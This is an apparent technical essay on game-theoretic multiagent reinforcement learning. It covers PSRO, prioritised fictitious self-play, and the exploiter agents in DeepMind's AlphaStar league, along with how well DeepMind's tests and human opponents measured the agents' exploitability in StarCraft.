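No routine calculation gives the best response to a StarCraft opponent. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which replaces such a calculation with reinforcement learning. Once the opponents stop changing, they are part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for a good response to them.

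PSRO starts with one policy that acts at random. In each round, it trains a new policy against opponents drawn from a mixture of the existing ones. The new policy then plays the others, and PSRO uses a table of the average results to choose the next mixture. Several older methods differ only in how they choose the mixture. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives a procedure close to self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle method.

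Vinyals and colleagues described league training as related to PSRO, with PFSP and the exploiters as its distinctive parts.

| | Double oracle | PSRO | AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents for a new response | Equilibrium mixture | Any mixture, including an equilibrium | For main agents, snapshots chosen by PFSP and current main agents |
| Search for the response | Exact calculation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
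| Learners | One new strategy per side in each round | One new policy per player in each round | Twelve agents at once, with main agents that never restart |
| Result | A mixture of strategies | A mixture of policies | One network for each race |

DeepMind could have chosen training opponents by solving for the league's equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of strategies, and DeepMind did compute such equilibria afterwards to analyse the league. But an equilibrium gives no weight to many of the known strategies, and Lanctot and colleagues warned that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents cannot generalise to situations those opponents never produce. They therefore used mixtures that gave every known policy at least a small share of the games.

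A crude early attack may be absent from the league's equilibrium because every recent agent can stop it. An agent trained only against the equilibrium would never face the attack and could forget how to stop it, which matters for a program that will meet human players. Under PFSP, the attack returns to the agent's training as soon as it starts to win again.

### From the average opponent to the worst one

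PSRO and the double oracle method produce a mixture, which protects a player by choosing among several strategies at random. DeepMind instead deployed one network for each race. In principle, each network could be as hard to exploit as a mixture, because it gives probabilities for its actions and can vary its openings. Unlike a rock-paper-scissors player, it can also scout and change its plans.

However, training against a fixed set of opponents does not encourage an agent to vary its play. As McMahan and colleagues noted, a fixed problem of this kind always has a best response that involves no randomness. In the league, PFSP might encourage variation, because the weights it gives to opponents change as the agent's results change.

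Vinyals and colleagues described f_hard, the weighting that favours the hardest opponents, as a smooth approximation to max-min optimisation. Let xᵢ be the agent's probability of beating snapshot i. Fictitious self-play maximises the average of the xᵢ, while max-min optimisation maximises the smallest of them. Some calculus shows how f_hard relates to both. If each snapshot's weight is (1 − xᵢ)^p, and the estimated win rates are up to date, then training pushes the agent to reduce the sum

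Σ (1 − xᵢ)^(p+1)

because the derivative of each term with respect to xᵢ is −(p+1)(1 − xᵢ)^p, which is proportional to the weight. When p is zero, the sum is just the agent's total rate of failure, and reducing it raises the average win rate. As p grows, the largest failure rate increasingly dominates the sum, so the agent improves most by working on its worst result.

Agent A might beat each ordinary snapshot in 99% of games but an exploiter's snapshot in only 10%, while agent B beats each ordinary snapshot in 95% of games and the exploiter's in 70%.

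| | Agent A | Agent B | Which training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, 99 ordinary snapshots | 98.1% | 94.8% | A |
| Sum for p = 1, 99 ordinary snapshots | 0.82 | 0.34 | B |
| Sum for p = 1, 899 ordinary snapshots | 0.90 | 2.34 | A |
| Sum for p = 2, 899 ordinary snapshots | 0.73 | 0.14 | B |

A has the better average result, although the exploiter beats it nine times out of ten. With p = 1, f_hard favours B in a small league, but in a league the size of AlphaStar's it favours A, because B's slightly worse results against 899 ordinary snapshots outweigh A's single large weakness. With p = 2, it favours B even in the large league. How closely f_hard approximates max-min therefore depends on the exponent p and the size of the league. DeepMind's description implies p = 1, while the open-source version of the league uses p = 2.

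The same sum shows why f_hard can encourage a single network to vary its play. If the league contains rock, paper and scissors, every possible strategy has an average win rate of 50%, counting draws as half a win, so maximising the average gives no reason to prefer one over another. With p = 1, the sum adds up the squares of the failure rates. Always playing rock gives failure rates of 0.5, 1 and 0, and a sum of 1.25. Playing each hand a third of the time gives three failure rates of 0.5 and a sum of 0.75, the lowest possible. If the estimated win rates lag behind the agent, though, training may keep pushing it towards whatever beats the snapshot that used to be hardest, and the agent could still cycle through the same strategies.

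f_hard approximates the worst case only among league members, however high the exponent. PFSP helps to lower e_L(s), but only the exploiters can narrow the gap between e_L(s) and e(s).

### Why a fragile exploiter can still help

An agent that always plays paper has an exploitability of 1, just like the rock player it beats. Adding the paper player to the league still allowed the main agent's exploitability to fall from 1 to zero. The double oracle method also builds the unexploitable mixture in rock-paper-scissors entirely from strategies that are as exploitable as possible. No single strategy has to be hard to exploit, as long as the strategies cover one another's weaknesses.

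A StarCraft player who sends everything into an early attack will probably lose if the attack fails. Keeping some units at home reduces this risk but weakens the attack, perhaps so much that it no longer exposes the opponent's weakness. An exploiter can ignore the risk because nobody will deploy it. This makes its search easier, since it only has to learn one plan that works against a few opponents, not how to defend itself against everyone else.

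PFSP suits such specialists because it weights each snapshot only by its record against the agent in training. The agent therefore keeps facing an exploiter that beats it, even if that exploiter loses to every other member of the league. DeepMind's exploiters were specialists of this kind, and nearly all of the league's rock-paper-scissors cycles involved at least one of them.

A fragile exploiter may teach the main agent too little. For example, the main agent may learn to stop an attack only when it comes at its usual time. Measured exploitability then falls, but true exploitability may hardly change. A more robust exploiter would force the main agent to find a more general defense, but would take longer to train.

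### How large and varied the league must be

Adding opponents to the league helps only if they differ in ways that affect results. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that a population playing rock-paper-scissors gains nothing from a second copy of scissors, and that no population gains from an agent whose results match those of a mixture of existing agents. They compared populations by relative population performance, the expected result when each population plays its equilibrium mixture against the other. If one population can reproduce every mixture available to another, it performs at least as well against any third population. Adding a strategy therefore never makes a population's best mixture worse by this measure, but this doesn't guarantee the same for an individual agent that trains against the population.

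They also defined a measure of useful variety, which they called effective diversity:

d = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(u(i, j), 0), summed over all pairs of agents

Here pᵢ is the weight of agent i in the population's equilibrium, and d measures how much the agents with positive weight beat one another. With rock, paper and scissors, three pairings are wins, each with a weight of 1/9, so d is 1/3. With only rock and scissors, the equilibrium is all rock and d is zero. Adding more strategies that lose to rock would leave d at zero.

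One of their findings seems to count against the league's design, because f_hard makes agents train on their weak points. Training rock against paper, which beats it, makes it more like scissors. If all three hands train in this way, they become more alike. Training each hand against the opponents it already beats has the opposite effect. In two games about dividing limited resources, a method built on this idea produced stronger populations than responding to the equilibrium or to an even mixture, and those two alternatives performed about equally well.

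This is less of a problem for the main agents than it seems. The three hands move towards the balanced strategy, which suits the agent that DeepMind will deploy because nobody can exploit it. But training partners are useful because they are extreme, so becoming balanced would make them less useful. League exploiters also use f_hard, so their variety probably depends more on the resets that send them back to human play.

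Czarnecki and colleagues worked out how much variety is enough in an idealised version of their spinning-top picture. They assumed that the strategies in a game fall into layers, that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and that cycles occur only within a layer. If the population includes every strategy in a layer, a new agent that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer, because no strategy beats itself. But if the layer contains five strategies and the population includes only three of them, the new agent may be one of the other two, and training may cycle without leaving the layer.

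"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that training reaches the top if the population has at least as many strategies as the highest layer it occupies, provided that this layer is above the widest one. Otherwise, the population has to be as large as the widest layer. A single opponent is therefore enough in a purely transitive game, where every layer contains one strategy.

Real games do not divide neatly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues used Nash clusters instead. The first cluster contains the strategies played in the game's equilibrium. Removing them and solving the remaining game gives the second cluster, and so on. If a population contains a whole cluster, any new agent that beats all its members must belong to a better cluster. This result does not cover agents that only beat them on average, which is another reason to prefer max-min to max-average. They cited AlphaStar's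 exploiters as an attempt at this kind of coverage.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested the effect of population size by sampling about 1,000 agents of varying skill in each of several board games, including Connect Four and Go on very small boards. Training began with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through the same agents without getting stronger. Larger ones improved but eventually got stuck in a cycle too. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training found the strongest agent in almost every experiment. In an artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no population was large enough to prevent cycling.

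Nobody knows the critical size for StarCraft. Finding the widest layer of a game would require examining every possible course of play, which would be enough to solve the game directly. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently. Starting from human play should reduce the number of opponents the league needs, because it places the agents higher on the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles. It also limits the strategies the agents are likely to try.

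Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape in StarCraft data, but the data came from AlphaStar's own league. They acknowledged that the shape reflects how the league produced its agents. For example, the league's earliest snapshots look designed to lose because all the later agents trained to beat them. We therefore cannot use the data to determine how much of StarCraft the league covered.

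### What the proofs do not cover

The convergence proof for fictitious play applies to the average of all past strategies, and the latest strategy may still be highly exploitable. DeepMind deployed the latest version of its main agent for each race, not an average of past versions, so the proof does not apply to the agents it deployed.

Lanctot and colleagues measured how much reward players lose by using one policy from a mixture. In their game of laser tag, two players with a limited view of a small map score points by hitting each other with a light beam. Policies that learned together often did much worse when paired with policies from a separate run of the same training. The researchers also used a parallel version of PSRO to train ten levels of policies, each responding to a mixture of those below it. The table shows how much of their average reward players lost when their partners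 came from a different run.

| Map | Independent learners | PSRO, full mixture | PSRO, top-level policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34% | 6% | 15% |
| Small 3 | 63% | 8% | 27% |
| Small 4 | 72% | 15% | 12% |

The single policy kept much of the benefit, but on two of the three maps it lost more than twice as much as the mixture. The game is not zero-sum and the partners were not trying to exploit anyone, so this is only indirect evidence about exploitability.

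The proof for the double oracle method also requires exact best responses, whereas reinforcement learning finds approximate ones. Suppose that an exploiter wins g on average against an agent, and that this is at most ε less than a perfect opponent would win. Then

g ≤ e(s) ≤ g + ε

In the robot problem ε is zero, but in StarCraft it is unknown, so an exploiter's result there establishes only the lower bound on exploitability. An exploiter that only breaks even shows nothing new, because exploitability is never below zero.

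Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, examined how far such lower bounds can fall below an agent's true exploitability. They trained exploiters that combined reinforcement learning with search and had access to the opponent's policy. They tested the method in a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em, against three very bad strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. They compared it with the one-step search that Lisý and Bowling had used against competition programs. The figures are in big blinds per game.

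| Strategy | Perfect opponent | Learned exploiter | One-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The one-step search did well against the player who always calls because the search assumes that opponents will call. Against the random player, where an exploiter has to plan several steps ahead, it missed a third of the available gain. The learned exploiter did well against the random player but missed nearly a third of the available gain against the player who always calls. If only one method had been used, its failure would have made the opponent look harder to exploit than it was.

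Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero and saved copies along the way. Their exploiter learned to beat a copy from 50,000 training steps but found no way to beat copies from 100,000 steps or later. Even the final program could beat the chess engine Stockfish only up to level 5, so better ways of playing against it almost certainly existed. Timbers and colleagues believed that the exploiter, which started from a random network, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. AlphaStar's main exploiters had a better chance of avoiding this problem, since they started from human play and met weaker snapshots first.

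In Go, the exploiter beat a much stronger program on a technicality, by steering the game to a position where the program ended play too early because it evaluated the position as won. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win, but most Go software uses scoring rules that don't remove them. The trick still worked when the program searched further ahead, although the exploiter took much longer to find it.

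That extra time matters because exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is to find a way to beat an agent. In a game like chess, a strong program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that always resigns can both have the maximum exploitability. Timbers and colleagues therefore proposed also recording how much training an exploiter needs. By that measure, a league can make an agent harder to exploit even when it leaves the agent's exploitability unchanged.

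## What did DeepMind's own tests show about the exploiters?

DeepMind could not calculate how exploitable its agents were, so it looked for indirect evidence. It ran ablations, training smaller leagues with parts of the method left out. It also played the snapshots of the full league against one another, and the main agents against opponents trained outside the league. The ablations matter most for judging the exploiters, because only the ablations include a league without exploiters.

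### Leagues with and without exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues trained three leagues in the simplified setting they used for their other comparisons: one map, Protoss against Protoss, and a limit of 10¹⁰ steps. The first league had only main agents. The second added main exploiters, and the third added league exploiters as well.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance of the whole league |
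|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 153 points, and adding league exploiters raised it by another 131. In this rating model, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 67% of games against main agents trained without exploiters. The game's built-in elite player rates 603 on the same scale. Adding prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) to plain self-play changed how agents chose their opponents, but raised the rating by only 21 points, much less than the exploiters did.

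Main exploiters added 153 points and league exploiters then added another 131, but this split may depend on the order in which they were added. The two types may partly do the same job, and none of the three leagues had league exploiters without main exploiters. League exploiters on their own might have supplied most of the gain.

The leagues with exploiters also had more agents. If each agent trained for 10¹⁰ steps, these leagues used more total computing power and produced more snapshots for the main agents to practise against. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from having more opponents, rather than from the exploiters' specific role. A league with extra main agents in place of the exploiters would have separated these two explanations.

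The runs were also short. At the full league's speed of 50,000 steps a second, an agent completes 10¹⁰ steps in a little over two days, about a nineteenth of the full training time. A main exploiter in the full league could spend up to 4 × 10⁹ steps on one attempt, so an exploiter that reached that limit every time would finish only two attempts. Either DeepMind shortened the attempts for these tests, or some of them succeeded early, or a handful of snapshots was enough to make a difference. In any case, the ablations cover the early part of training, when the main agents probably had the most obvious weaknesses, and don't measure how much the exploiters contributed in the sixth week.

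### What the Elo ratings can miss

DeepMind calculated each rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of 57 test agents. Seventeen were validation agents, which followed particular human strategies and had trained without exploiters. The other 40 were the full league's first 20 main agent snapshots and first 20 league exploiter snapshots for Protoss. If those agents saved snapshots about every half day, all 40 date from roughly the first nine days of training.

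More than a third of the test agents were league exploiters, the type of agent that only the third league had trained against. They came from the same method and supervised starting point as the ones in that league, so they may well have found similar tricks, even though they were different snapshots. This could have inflated the last 131 points. It is less of a concern for the 153 points from the main exploiters, because the test set contained no main exploiters. Separate results for the 17 validation agents would have helped, since they were trained without either kind of exploiter, but the rating combines all 57 opponents.

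A single rating can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose agent A wins half its games against each of the 57 test agents, while agent B does the same against 56 of them but loses every game to the last. Against this set, A has an exploitability of zero and B has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Yet B's average win rate is 49.1%, which puts its rating only about 14 points below A's. With 11,000 games, chance alone typically shifts a rating by about 8 points, and differences between training runs could shift it further.

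Elo has this limitation because it reduces each player's strength to a single number. An all-rock, an all-paper and an all-scissors player would all get the same rating as one who chooses evenly at random among the three moves, although only the random player is unexploitable.

The comparison of self-play with the mixture of self-play and PFSP shows this happening in StarCraft. The 21-point difference implies that the mixture would win only about 51% of games against the self-play agent. But the self-play agent forgot far more, with a lowest win rate against its own past versions that averaged 46%. At a typical point in training, it won less than half its games against some earlier version of itself, and its rating barely reflected this. The lowest win rate is also an imperfect measure, because each agent faces only its own past. An agent that has always played in one style may beat all its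 old versions and still be helpless against a style it never tried.

Vinyals and colleagues also compared PFSP with fictitious self-play in more detail. PFSP produced a stronger population, a less exploitable solution, and a final agent that did better against its own league. This supports the method of choosing opponents that the exploiters depended on, though the agents in this comparison trained without exploiters.

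Ratings on the test set depended on more than speed. When DeepMind doubled the limit on how many actions an agent could take per minute, the rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411, and with no limit it fell to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that agents with faster control may have spent their training refining it instead of learning varied strategies. If they were right, the ratings partly reflect variety, and part of the exploiters' contribution may have been variety.

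### How one league compares with another

Relative population performance (RPP) comes closer to measuring exploitability, because each side may choose its best mixture of players. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that player i of league A beats player j of league B. Treat the choice of player as a game in its own right, and let p and q be the two leagues' equilibrium mixtures in that game. Then

RPP(A, B) = Σ pᵢ Pᵢⱼ qⱼ, summed over all i in A and j in B

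which is how often A wins when both leagues choose as well as they can. In DeepMind's version 50% means that the leagues are equal. Balduzzi and colleagues, who introduced the measure, counted a loss as negative, so equality was zero.

Suppose league A has a main agent and an exploiter, and league B has players X and Y. The table gives the win rates of A's players.

| | Against X | Against Y |
|---|---|---|
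| Main agent | 90% | 30% |
| Exploiter | 40% | 80% |

If A had only the main agent, B would always send Y, and A's RPP would be 30%. With the exploiter added, A does best by using the main agent 40% of the time and the exploiter 60%. A then wins 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% of games against X and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60% against Y. B cannot reduce this win rate, so A's RPP is 60%.

Adding the exploiter has doubled the league's RPP, but the main agent is unchanged and still loses to Y in 70% of games. The same may have happened in DeepMind's ablation, because the rise from 6% to 62% is in the performance of whole leagues, including their exploiters, not of the main agents that DeepMind deployed.

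A low RPP also limits how well each agent in the league can do, because no agent can have a better worst result than the league's best mixture, which could consist of that agent alone. The league without exploiters had an RPP of 6%, so each of its agents must lose at least 94% of its games to some player in the reference population, the league on the other side of the comparison. Ignoring draws, that is an exploitability of at least 0.88. The second league's RPP of 35% implies an exploitability of at least 0.30 for each of its agents. The third league's 62% sets no such minimum, but a main agent in that league could still do far worse against its hardest opponent than the league's best mixture does against its own.

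Vinyals and colleagues did not say which agents made up the reference population, which makes the percentages harder to interpret. If it included agents from late in the full league, the main agents may have lost 94% of games because they were much weaker overall, without their opponents needing any special trick.

Reporting the main agents separately matters because the figure for a whole league can hide their improvement, as it did in the StarCraft study *TStarBot-X*. The study compared its own modified league with a reconstruction of AlphaStar's, training each for a week. The modified league's overall RPP was only slightly higher, but the RPP of its main agents was clearly higher. *TStarBot-X* attributed this difference to the exploiters, many of which were reset to their supervised agents early on and had fewer processors to train with than those in the reconstruction. In AlphaStar's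 case, the figure for the whole league could have exaggerated the main agents' improvement instead.

### Seventeen human strategies

DeepMind trained the 17 validation agents separately from the league, each with a fixed strategy statistic z taken from a hand-picked set of interesting human strategies. One strategy was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive towers next to the opponent's base at the start of the game, and another was to build flying units early. As the full league trained, its main agents played 160 games against each validation agent, and DeepMind tracked the share of these strategies they could beat.

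The published descriptions of this test conflict, most likely because the chart's caption has the two sides the wrong way round. The caption says the chart shows the proportion of validation agents "that beat the main agents" in more than 80 of 160 games, and that this proportion rose steadily, which would mean the main agents were getting worse. But the caption also presents the rise as evidence of robustness, the chart's axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten", and the main text of the article by Vinyals and colleagues says the main agents did better against the validation agents over time.

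On that reading, the main agents learned to beat more and more strategies used by opponents they had never trained against, so they weren't merely memorising how to defeat the league's own snapshots. But the pass mark was low, because a main agent that won 81 of 160 games counted as having beaten a strategy, the same as one that won all 160. An agent whose true win rate was 45% would still reach 81 wins in about 9% of such tests.

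The validation strategies were probably less new to the main agents than the opponents were. Because the main agents played one another while following z from human games, they could have faced many cannon rushes without any exploiter. Vinyals and colleagues described the strategies as unseen, but a hand-picked set of human strategies can't include a trick that no human has thought of.

The validation agents learned to carry out one strategy well against opponents in their own training. They also did not adapt to AlphaStar's main agents or try to exploit any particular opponent. Like the existing programs in the rock-paper-scissors pool, they may therefore reveal only part of an agent's exploitability.

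DeepMind also did not compare the main agents with one that had trained for 44 days without exploiters. The main agents became much stronger during that time, and a stronger player will usually beat more of any fixed set of opponents. The rising share of strategies they beat is consistent with exploiters having made them robust, but also with ordinary improvement.

### The league's progress over 44 days

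After training, DeepMind ran a tournament between all the snapshots. The analysis of the league used about 130 million games. That is roughly 330 per pair of players if the games were spread evenly, so chance had little effect on most of the win rates.

The main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races, while the main exploiters' ratings fell. Vinyals and colleagues interpreted the decline as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but it could also mean that the exploiters were no longer good enough to find the remaining weaknesses. The rating is a poor guide to a main exploiter's success because it reflects results against the entire league, not just the current main agents.

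DeepMind also calculated the league's equilibrium mixture at each stage of training. Most of the weight was on recent main agents. Player 40, for example, entered the mixture when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, after about ten newer versions of the same agent had appeared. If training had been repeatedly cycling through the same strategies, old snapshots would have kept returning to the mixture, because they would have been needed to beat newer ones.

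This is good evidence against the kind of cycling that affects plain self-play. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, because the mixture can include only strategies that some agent in the league has learned. If the agents had learned only rock and paper, all the weight would be on paper, and the chart would not show paper's weakness until an exploiter learned scissors.

The published chart identifies players by their main agent number, so readers can't tell from it how much weight the exploiters had. This would have been useful to know, because an exploiter with substantial weight late in training would be a necessary part of the league's best mixture, and perhaps a player that the main agents hadn't learned to counter.

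Another chart tracks which units the Protoss agents built. The exploiters moved rapidly between different combinations of units, while the main agents changed more gradually. The resets and the freedom from z seem to have produced variety, as DeepMind intended. However, the chart doesn't show whether the unusual armies led to different results, and two attacks with the same units can differ completely in timing. The chart also leaves out workers and buildings, so a cannon rush, which needs little more than a worker and some towers, would hardly appear in it.

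### Three million circular triples

Vinyals and colleagues counted the groups of three players in the league that beat one another in a circle, with each player winning at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3,000,000 of these groups included at least one exploiter, and about 200 contained only main agents.

Most of the league's players were exploiters, so most of its possible triples include one, which makes the ratio of 15,000 to 1 less striking. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) analysed the league's results in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* and gave the exact number of players as 888, which allows 888 × 887 × 886 / 6, or about 116 million, triples. If around 260 of the players were main agents, as the snapshot schedule suggests, the shares are roughly as follows.

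| Triples | Possible (estimate) | Circular | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 2.9 million | 200 | 0.007% |
| At least one exploiter | 113 million | 3,000,000 | 2.6% |

By this estimate, a triple with an exploiter in it was nearly 400 times as likely to be circular as one without. No more than about a quarter of the triples in any league can be circular, even when win rates just above 50% count, so the league's 2.6% was about a tenth of the maximum.

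The exploiters therefore brought many non-transitive strategies into the league, but the main agents mostly avoided cycling through strategies that beat one another. Newer main agents consistently beat both older main agents and the exploiters. The designers hoped for this result, but the training also came close to rewarding it directly, since PFSP made the main agents play more often against snapshots that beat them.

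Some of the 3,000,000 circular triples may consist of three exploiters that beat one another but lose to every main agent, and we learn little about the main agents from these. But any circular triple that contains both types must include an exploiter that beats a main agent in at least 70% of games, which gives that main agent an exploitability of at least 0.4. Without a breakdown of the count by agent type and date, we can't tell whether most of these weaknesses belonged to the early snapshots or whether some lasted until the end.

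Omidshafiei and colleagues, also at DeepMind, drew a network of the 888 players, with arrows pointing from each player towards those that beat it, and grouped players with similar positions in the network. Three groups consisted of weak agents from the start of training. A fourth contained mainly specialised exploiters, and the last two contained league exploiters and main agents, with the main agents generally stronger. When the researchers removed the three weakest groups and repeated the analysis, they found a series of progressively stronger agents, plus one outlier that clearly beat several of the groups, so the order wasn't perfectly transitive even among the strong players.

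Like Czarnecki and colleagues, they warned that the league's results describe its agents and not StarCraft itself. Agents trained to win can give a misleading picture of a game, as happened with Go. Omidshafiei and colleagues examined seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and found that they formed a perfect ranking with no cycles. When they sampled a wide range of players for Go on a 3×3 board, including some that tried to lose, they found a strongly cyclic structure. The boards differ greatly in size, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a game may have many cycles even when strong agents from one training program show few.

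## What weaknesses did human opponents find?

DeepMind had trained nearly all the opponents in its own tests. Human players could try strategies that no agent in the league had learned, and some of these players won. AlphaStar's best-known loss came in January 2019, when the Polish professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz beat a prototype on a live broadcast. Other players beat later versions in public ranked games that summer, and DeepMind released recordings of those games.

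### MaNa's raid

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had won all ten games it played in private the month before, five against MaNa, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, and five against his team-mate Dario "TLO" Wünsch. TLO usually plays Zerg and had prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss, according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019). MaNa then played one more game, live, against a new agent.

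This agent built a large army, mainly of Stalkers, and marched it towards MaNa's base. MaNa sent a Warp Prism, a flying transport, into the agent's base with a couple of ground units on board. According to The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, the raid could do some damage but was not a serious threat. The agent still brought its whole army home. MaNa flew his units away when the army arrived and came back after it set off again. The agent responded in the same way each time, until MaNa had an army strong enough to beat it. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), on the website of MaNa's team, reported that his army was largely Immortals, which are strong against Stalkers. Synced described Stalkers, not airborne units, luring the agent back, but agreed that it kept making the same mistake.

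The agent could have done better by leaving a few Stalkers at home, since they can shoot at aircraft, or by ignoring the raid and attacking MaNa's base. One viewer who studied the replay but admitted to knowing little about Protoss mirror games thought the agent had been well ahead in both income and army before it got stuck.

The Escapist blamed the loss on AlphaStar's inability to learn during a game. The network's weights stay fixed while it plays, but it has a memory of everything it has observed since the game began, so an agent could learn in training to treat a third raid differently from the first. It would need practice against opponents who raid repeatedly and win when it responds badly, and an exploiter is meant to be that kind of opponent.

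### Why the January loss does not test the final league

MaNa's opponent came from an earlier and different league, which DeepMind described in its January post.

| | Earlier league | Final league |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Training time | 14 days | 44 days |
| New agents start from | Existing agents in the league | The supervised agent |
| Goals | Set separately for each agent, and adjusted during training | Fixed for main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters |
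| Sent to play humans | A different agent for each game | One network for each race |

Some agents in the earlier league trained to beat one opponent, much as a main exploiter does. Others had to beat a range of opponents while building more of a certain unit. But the January post described no permanent main agents and no exploiters that reset to imitating human play after each attempt.

For the December games, DeepMind drew its agents from the league's equilibrium mixture. Synced reported that David Silver, one of the project's leaders, called them "the least exploitable set of five agents". TLO and MaNa played a different agent in every game, so a weakness they noticed in one agent might be absent from the next.

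The agent that lost in January was a new one, not part of this mixture. DeepMind had trained it against the league for only seven days, and it was the first to play with a restricted view. The December agents could observe every visible unit on the map at once, while the new one had to move a camera, like a human player, and remember what was happening elsewhere. It still rated above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, almost as high as a similar agent without the restriction and well above either professional. That rating came from games between agents, so a trick that none of them used could not lower it.

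Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought the camera and the new agent's short training were more likely explanations for the loss than flaws that all the agents had shared from the start. The new agent seemed less willing than the others to split its forces. It had also trained for only as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But Korzekwa could not rule out shared flaws, because he did not know whether any agent in the league had learned to raid as MaNa did.

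AlphaStar's speed may have hidden such flaws in December. Korzekwa measured each side's actions per minute over five seconds of combat. Professionals playing one another usually peaked between 200 and 350. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy, in every game it won against MaNa. A player with that much control can win battles with the wrong army, and viewers of the December games noted that the agent's Stalkers had beaten a mass of Immortals while fighting in three places at once. DeepMind instead credited the December wins to better decisions, citing the camera agent's high rating.

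MaNa won by finding and exploiting a weakness in one half-trained agent within a single game. The exploiters in the final league might have found it too.

### The games on Battle.net

DeepMind tested the final league's agents on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which pairs players of similar rating. In July 2019 the two companies announced that AlphaStar would play on the European server against people who had opted in, as most players did. It played under anonymous account names, so opponents did not know when they were facing it. AlphaStar also had no information about their identities.

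Vinyals and colleagues entered three versions for each race.

| Version | League training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 30 | Average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players |
| Midpoint | 27 days | Up to 60 | Among the top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days | 30 | 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players |

About 90,000 players on the server were active enough to have a rank. For comparison, TLO's own rating was about 6,336.

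DeepMind stopped the midpoint test while the ratings were still rising, because the program had lost its anonymity after 50 games. For the final version it spread the games over several accounts, partly to make AlphaStar harder to identify. It then calculated the ratings from the results, using Blizzard's model of how ratings predict wins:

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568)

Here r is AlphaStar's rating, rᵢ is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference between the two ratings into a probability. Over 30 evenly matched games, chance typically shifts a rating estimate by about 130 points.

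Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to measure AlphaStar's strength against opponents who were not adapting to it. They acknowledged that this did not show how far someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. A ranking rating cannot measure this either, because it depends on how often opponents use a winning strategy. Suppose one strategy beats the agent every time, only one opponent in 20 uses it, and the agent wins 60% of its other games. Its overall win rate is then 57%, which lowers its rating by about 44 points, much less than the typical error. In more than a fifth of 30-game tests, no opponent would use the strategy. The agent's exploitability is still 1, because a player who knew the strategy could win every game.

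Finding such a trick usually takes several games against the same opponent. On Battle.net, players did not know which opponent was AlphaStar and could not ask to play it again. Huang and colleagues later tested their own program by having three professionals play it 20 times each and encouraging them to look for weaknesses. The program was ahead of all three at first. Its win rate fell as they got to know it, but it still won at least half its games against each.

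On Battle.net, AlphaStar's win rates against stronger and weaker opponents closely followed the rating model, as those of top human players did. If many ordinary players had found an easy way to beat it, it would probably have lost to low-rated opponents more often than the model predicted. But the final version played only 90 games across the three races, too few to reveal a weakness that opponents rarely find by accident.

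### Cannons outside the base

A replay lists the commands each player gave, so anyone with the game can use it to watch the match. Huang and colleagues examined the released replays and reported that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, such as the Cannon Rush.

In a Cannon Rush, a Protoss player sends a worker across the map at the start of the game and builds a Pylon near the opponent's base, preferably out of sight. The Pylon powers Photon Cannons, towers that shoot at anything in range. Once the first cannon is working, it protects the next one during construction, and the attacker keeps building cannons farther forward until they can hit the opponent's workers and buildings. The attacker has put many resources into towers that cannot move, and is in trouble if the attack fails. A defender who spots the Pylon early can send workers to destroy the cannons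 before they are finished, but a minute later the defender's few units may not be able to get near them.

Defending against a Cannon Rush depends on looking around one's own base in the first minutes of the game. Huang and colleagues wrote that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and did not know what its opponents were doing, which made it fragile against this attack when both sides played Protoss. They had a reason to stress this weakness because they were introducing a program with better scouting, but anyone can check the public replays.

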